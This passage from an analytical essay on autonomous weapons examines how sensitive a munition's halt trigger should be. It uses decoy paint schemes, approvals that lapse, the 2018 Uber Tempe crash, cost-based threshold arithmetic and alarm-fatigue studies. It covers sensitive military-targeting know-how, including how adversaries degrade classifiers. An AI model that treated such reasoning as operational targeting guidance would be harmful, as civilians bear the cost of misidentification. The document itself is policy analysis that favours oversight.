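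The attacker will be tempted to respond to the paint by making the trigger less sensitive, but that could put civilian lorry drivers at greater risk. Suppose a munition halts for 90% of striped trucks and for 90% of civilian lorries of types it has never encountered. If engineers raise the threshold until only 20% of striped trucks cause a halt, the share for unfamiliar lorries might fall to 30%, because the score measures how unusual a vehicle looks, not whether it is military. Retraining on striped trucks is safer because it makes one pattern familiar and leaves the threshold unchanged.

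Retraining takes time, however, and each new countermeasure outdates the validated envelope. Suppose the munition recognises 97% of ordinary trucks but only 40% of striped ones, and the enemy paints stripes on another tenth of its trucks every week. After six weeks, the munition recognises 63% of trucks overall. If collecting pictures, retraining and testing take eight weeks and the enemy changes its pattern every six weeks, each update arrives after the enemy has stopped using the pattern it was meant for.

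New software also needs new tests, so commanders have to choose between a tested model that the enemy has learned to defeat and a current model that nobody has tested. If units retrained their drones in the field, as Mushtra-E is meant to allow, commanders would face that choice with every update.

### Letting approval lapse

One proposal would have a weapon's approval lapse after a set time, or after a known change in enemy practice, until testers have tried it under current conditions. US policy does not require this. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also requires a yearly review of the directive, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, but that review does not cover weapon approvals. The directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries but sets no expiry date for the results.

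A set time is simple to enforce, but its length is hard to choose. Suppose that important changes arrive at random, on average every τ days, and that nobody notices them between tests. An approval that lasts T days is then out of date for an average share of 1 − (1 − e^(−T/τ)) / (T/τ) of its life. With τ at 90 days, a rough reading of "every few months", the figures are:

| Length of approval | Chance of a change before it lapses | Average share of time out of date |
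|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 76% |
| 90 days | 63% | 37% |
| 30 days | 28% | 15% |
| 7 days | 7% | 4% |

An approval that lapsed only once a year would be close to useless in a war like this one, while weekly renewal would require constant testing. If each approval required 59 error-free trials, enough to show an error rate below 5%, monthly renewal would take about 700 trials a year for a single type of vehicle.

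Letting approval lapse only after a known change requires less testing, because testers work only when something has changed. The first confirmed photograph of a striped truck could have suspended approval for attacks on trucks the same day. But this rule works only if someone notices the change, and the decoys that matter most are those nobody has recognised. A fixed limit of a month or two on each approval would be a reasonable backstop.

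An enemy could also exploit the rule. If one photograph grounds every munition, an enemy could paint a few vehicles and turn the lapse into a provoked halt for the whole fleet. Two precautions would limit this. The lapse could cover only the affected target type and region, so that striped trucks near Zaporizhzhia did not stop attacks on radars elsewhere. A lapsed weapon could also keep flying with a person selecting each target, which would supply the pictures that developers need for retraining.

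Commanders would still object to the delay. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate. This is a better reason to keep tests short than to skip them. Without tests, an army learns only from its strikes, and it cannot learn from a strike on a decoy that it has wrongly recorded as a success.

### Whether human gunners do better

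Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that enemies deceive people too. In Kosovo, human crews carried out the attacks on decoys. A NATO pilot from that war recalled in NDU Press (2019) that decoys multiplied as it went on, and a former alliance commander, quoted in Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick*, said that NATO had hit a lot of dummy targets. A letter giving Newsweek's side in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the search team's view that pilots had probably misidentified many vehicles, some of them civilian.

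A pilot at 15,000 feet may have no better evidence than a classifier for telling a good decoy from a real vehicle, but a person immediately recognizes a vehicle disguised with paint. A fair comparison would therefore test people and software on the same images of decoys and disguised vehicles, and would probably find that each makes mistakes the other does not.

Autonomous drones and human pilots also differ in how their mistakes spread. If a paint scheme fools one drone, it will probably fool every drone with the same software, so 30 launches in a day could produce 30 identical failures. Thirty pilots would not all make the same mistake, and once one of them works out that the striped vehicles are trucks, that pilot can tell the others at the next morning's briefing.

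## Choosing how easily the trigger fires

Developers can be tempted to make a trigger less sensitive even when no enemy is provoking it. In 2018 Uber was testing automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, with software that waited one second before emergency braking, because the company worried about false alarms. On the evening of 18 March one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

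### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and an operator in the driving seat was supposed to take over if anything went wrong. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | The software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
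| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so an emergency |

The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but the software did not treat crossing there as a likely goal.

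By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than its limit of 7 m/s². The software then waited one second, which gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded during the wait. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. After the second ended, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

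The wait was a persistence requirement, and it took up one of the 1.2 seconds available. The software also limited how fast the braking could build up, which would have reduced the benefit of removing the wait. Based on the recorded speeds, a car that began braking at once under that limit would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

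The software detected the emergency too late mainly because the labels kept changing. If the car had braked at the change to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have stopped short of her even with the gentle build-up. A trigger that counted label changes might have braked then, but it would also have reacted to every harmless object that the software could not label consistently. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so a trigger that fired falsely on one trip in 1,000 would have caused 50 needless emergency stops, each of which could have led to the car being hit from behind.

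The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system under development, but Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

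### When a halt is worth its cost

The receiver operating characteristic curve, which AUROC summarises, shows every pair of detection and false-halt rates that a trigger can have, but choosing a pair requires weighing the consequences of missed anomalies against those of false halts.

The rule for when to halt comes from comparing the expected losses of halting and continuing. Let *p* be the probability, given the current reading, that the munition is outside its validated envelope. Let M be the loss from missing an anomaly and F the loss from a false halt, with zero loss for correct decisions.

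- Carrying on costs M with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*M.
- Halting costs F with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)F.

Halting is cheaper when *p*M > (1 − *p*)F. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the rule:

halt when [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × M > F.

The term in square brackets is the odds of an anomaly. If a miss is as bad as 50 false halts, the munition should halt whenever *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This rule is right even though most of those halts will turn out to be unnecessary.

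The odds depend on the reading and on how common anomalies were to begin with. By Bayes' theorem, they equal the odds before the reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often such a reading occurs outside the envelope than inside. If π is the share of engagements with an anomaly, the munition should halt when

L > [(1 − π) / π] × (F / M).

The right-hand side is also the slope of the curve at its best point, as an appendix from the National Academies shows for diagnostic tests. Where the curve is steeper than this, lowering the threshold catches enough extra anomalies to outweigh the extra false halts.

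*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. This is a reason to account for the costs in the threshold rather than by training on a larger share of anomalies. But the rule needs a reliable value for *p*, and a classifier's confidence is least reliable in the new conditions that the trigger exists to detect.

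### Two settings over 1,000 engagements

Suppose that 20 engagements in 1,000 involve an anomaly, and that the designers can choose between two settings.

| | Sensitive: 95% detection, 5% false halts | Tolerant: 80% detection, 1% false halts |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught | 19 | 16 |
| Anomalies missed | 1 | 4 |
| False halts | 49 | About 10 |
| Share of halts that are correct | 28% | 62% |

The sensitive setting catches three more anomalies but causes about 39 more false halts. It is the better choice only if missing one anomaly is worse than about 13 false halts.

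By the same arithmetic, having no trigger is best if a miss is less than about 0.6 times as bad as a false halt. Halting every time would catch the last anomaly but cause 931 more false halts, so it is best only if a miss is more than 931 times as bad as a false halt. A commander who believes this should have a person approve every attack instead of using the autonomous mode.

A missed anomaly doesn't always lead to a wrong strike. If the munition misidentifies 3% of objects inside its envelope and 40% outside it, each miss adds about 0.37 wrong strikes on average. If a miss is as bad as 13 false halts, a wrong strike is then as bad as about 35.

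Any threshold implies a trade-off between civilian deaths and lost attacks, even though some people will understandably refuse to weigh one against the other. Officials who choose the tolerant setting over the sensitive one are acting as if three missed anomalies matter less than 39 lost attacks. Stating the trade-off at least lets others dispute it.

The break-even figure of 13 holds only when one engagement in 50 involves an anomaly.

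| Anomalies per 1,000 engagements | Correct share of halts, sensitive setting | Correct share of halts, tolerant setting | False halts a miss must be worth for the sensitive setting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 133 |
| 20 | 28% | 62% | 13 |
| 200 | 83% | 95% | 1.1 |

When anomalies are rare, even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms. People often overlook this, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In an extreme example from computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large site where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

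### Hunting vehicles and stopping warheads

For a munition that hunts vehicles, a false halt usually means a missed chance to strike, or a delay of only a few minutes if the munition can circle while an operator looks at the picture. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports an argument by Larry Lewis, of the US research organisation CNA, that forces should accept more risk to machines in order to protect people. An uncrewed system can wait or move closer for a better look, and if the enemy destroys it meanwhile, nobody dies. This lowers F in the rule.

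In missile defence, a false halt may let a warhead through. Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft kills two people and a warhead that gets through kills 20 on average. A miss is then a tenth as bad as a false halt, and the weapon should hold fire only when the probability that the track is friendly exceeds 20/22, or 91%. For the vehicle hunter, where a miss was as bad as 50 false halts, the threshold was 2%. If the estimated probability of an anomaly were 10% for both weapons, the vehicle hunter should halt and the missile defence should fire.

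An accurate probability therefore matters more for the missile defence, because it will fire even when considerable doubt remains. In 2003 there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so Patriot's missile symbols should have been trusted less than they were.

The US Army now in effect uses a different setting for each kind of target. According to Brookings, its air-defence manual lets Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This makes sense because ballistic and anti-radiation missiles leave the least time to respond. But the software classifies each target, and it had labelled the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 as ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, so they would still have fallen under the more permissive setting.

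### Many checks in one engagement

The false-halt rates of 5% and 1% apply to whole engagements, but a trigger that checks repeatedly, like a satellite receiver testing its position every second, can raise a false alarm at each check. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of normal engagements would end in a false halt. To keep the total at 5%, the false-alarm rate per check could be no higher than about one in 390.

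Real readings are not independent, so engineers have to measure the total false-alarm rate. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms meant to predict when a driver would take over from a car's automation. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval raised a false alarm in 10.0% of the longer windows and detected 57% of the takeovers. Setting the threshold on the highest score in each window reduced false alarms to 2.3% of windows and detection to 33%. Only 20% of takeovers were preceded by an alarm at least a second earlier. A detection rate for a weapon should count only halts that come early enough for it to break off the engagement.

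Requiring two high readings in a row would bring the total chance of a false alarm across the 20 independent checks below 5% without changing the threshold. This works badly when the cause lasts. If low sun dazzles the camera for three seconds, the second reading will be as high as the first. A longer wait would outlast the glare, but at Tempe a one-second wait used up most of the time available.

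A weapon could use a lower threshold for a mild response than for a drastic one. Alerting the Tempe operator needlessly would have done far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so under the decision rule the alert should have come first, while there was still time to brake. A munition might look again from another angle at a lower reading and break off the attack only at a higher one.

### Rates that tests cannot settle

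The worked example treats all its rates as known, but suppose they came from a trial of 1,000 engagements with the same counts. The false-halt rate would be estimated from 980 normal engagements, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.6%. The detection rate would be estimated from only 20 anomalies, with an interval of about 75% to almost 100%. The share of anomalies could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even with the other rates fixed, the break-even figure falls from 22 false halts to eight as the share rises across that range.

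False-alarm rates measured in short tests can look more precise than they are. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a driving aid that uses sound to detect hazards hidden from its cameras. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on false alarms per window produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. But the recordings contained only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of hazard-free driving, so each false alarm added 9.7 to the hourly rate. The rate of 58 comes from just six alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 20 to 130 an hour.

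Operational records would add data on false halts but little on misses, which operators seldom notice. Reviewers could look for misses in a random sample of the engagements that the trigger let through. At the sensitive setting, one of those 932 engagements contains an anomaly, and a review of 100 would find it about one time in nine. Testers can stage more anomalies to better estimate detection of the kinds they thought of, but a staged trial cannot show how common anomalies are in a war.

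### What operators do with frequent alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers in almost all safety-related work set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Most alarms are then false, and people may respond to them slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led staff to silence or ignore alarms.

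Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group worked unaided and the others had an automatic alarm. Over 80 trials, one version of the alarm made no errors, another missed 32 faults, and a third raised 32 false alarms. Higher values in the last column mean the students were better at telling faults from normal readings.

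| Alarm | Average time to report a fault | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| No errors | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

The alarm that sometimes went off falsely was worse than no alarm. Students took longer to respond to it even when it was right, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at following the target than students with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. The experiment was small, though, and its faults occurred in half the trials, far more often than real faults do.

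Evidence from real work is more mixed. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, taken from five US air traffic control centres. Of these warnings, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when the false-alarm rate was above 20%.

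The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the warning came. A weapon's operator may lack that advantage. An operator who is alerted only when a munition halts has little information beyond what the munition provides, and must decide quickly whether to approve the attack. If most halts have been false alarms, the operator can easily fall into the habit of approving attacks without much thought.

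That habit could cancel the benefit of a sensitive trigger. Suppose operators wrongly re-approve 10% of correct halts at the tolerant setting, where most halts are correct, and 30% at the sensitive setting, where most are false. The tolerant trigger would then stop 14.4 of the 20 anomalous attacks, and the sensitive one 13.3. These percentages are invented, but testers could measure the real ones by including operators in the trials.

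If alarms are rare, operators may stop watching for them. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that seldom fails, and the operator of Uber's car in Tempe had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car kept driving during its one-second wait, whereas a munition with a halt trigger stops attacking until someone approves, so if its operator is inattentive, the munition may miss an attack. That protection disappears if the weapon resumes by itself after a time limit.

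### Who should set the threshold

Dixon and colleagues write that the system designer typically sets the threshold. Designers know the curve best because they have the test data, but they don't know where a commander will use the weapon or how much a lost attack would matter there. Their own incentives also matter. Uber alone decided on the one-second wait. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists a recommendation that the US road-safety regulator require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing, and that the regulator check the assessment for appropriate safeguards. Senior reviewers of autonomous weapons could check a threshold in the same way if they asked for the two error rates behind it.

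The case for letting commanders adjust the trigger is that they know the stakes and something about local conditions. An army moving into a city its weapons were never tested in might go from two anomalies per 1,000 engagements to 200, and by the break-even table a much more sensitive setting would then be better. Other conditions favour a less sensitive setting. An air-defence battery facing a mass missile attack has more to lose from each false halt, and an enemy who deliberately provokes halts can make the approved setting useless.

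However, commanders notice false halts far more than missed anomalies, so experience will tend to push them towards a threshold that causes fewer halts. This pressure is greatest during heavy fighting, when people have the least time to estimate how common anomalies have become. Changing the setting can also lead others who rely on the weapon to make mistakes, as when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" without considering that they were in automatic mode.

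Telling operators about a change reduces that last problem. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 students to find mines in sonar images with the help of recognition software. The software's false-alarm rate was 12% in one block of trials and 24% in another, while its overall accuracy stayed at 83%. Before each block, half the students heard that "your commander has set the sensitivity" high or low, and what false-alarm rate to expect. The uninformed students became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms, while the informed students hardly changed and trusted the software more. The informed students were no more accurate, however, and at the higher false-alarm rate both groups were worse at telling mines from other objects than they had been without the software.

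It would be workable for officials to approve a range of thresholds and for commanders to choose within it before launch. This needs little extra testing, because testers who record the anomaly score from every trial can calculate afterwards how often any threshold would have halted the weapon, at least up to the first halt. Commanders could tighten the setting within the range at any time, but loosening it would need a second person's agreement and a recorded reason. A setting outside the range would need new approval because it would put the weapon outside its validated envelope.

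In an emergency, officials may not be able to give that approval in time. A commander whose base is under missile attack would then have to break the rule or accept the false halts. To avoid this, officials could approve a looser emergency setting for defensive weapons in advance. A weapon hunting vehicles can usually break off and try again, so a looser setting is seldom justified for it.

Another option is to restrict where the system operates until the sensitive setting causes few false alarms. Uber did this after the crash. It shortened the one-second wait in stages while checking the effects, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. By then the company had improved the software and was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph instead of 45.
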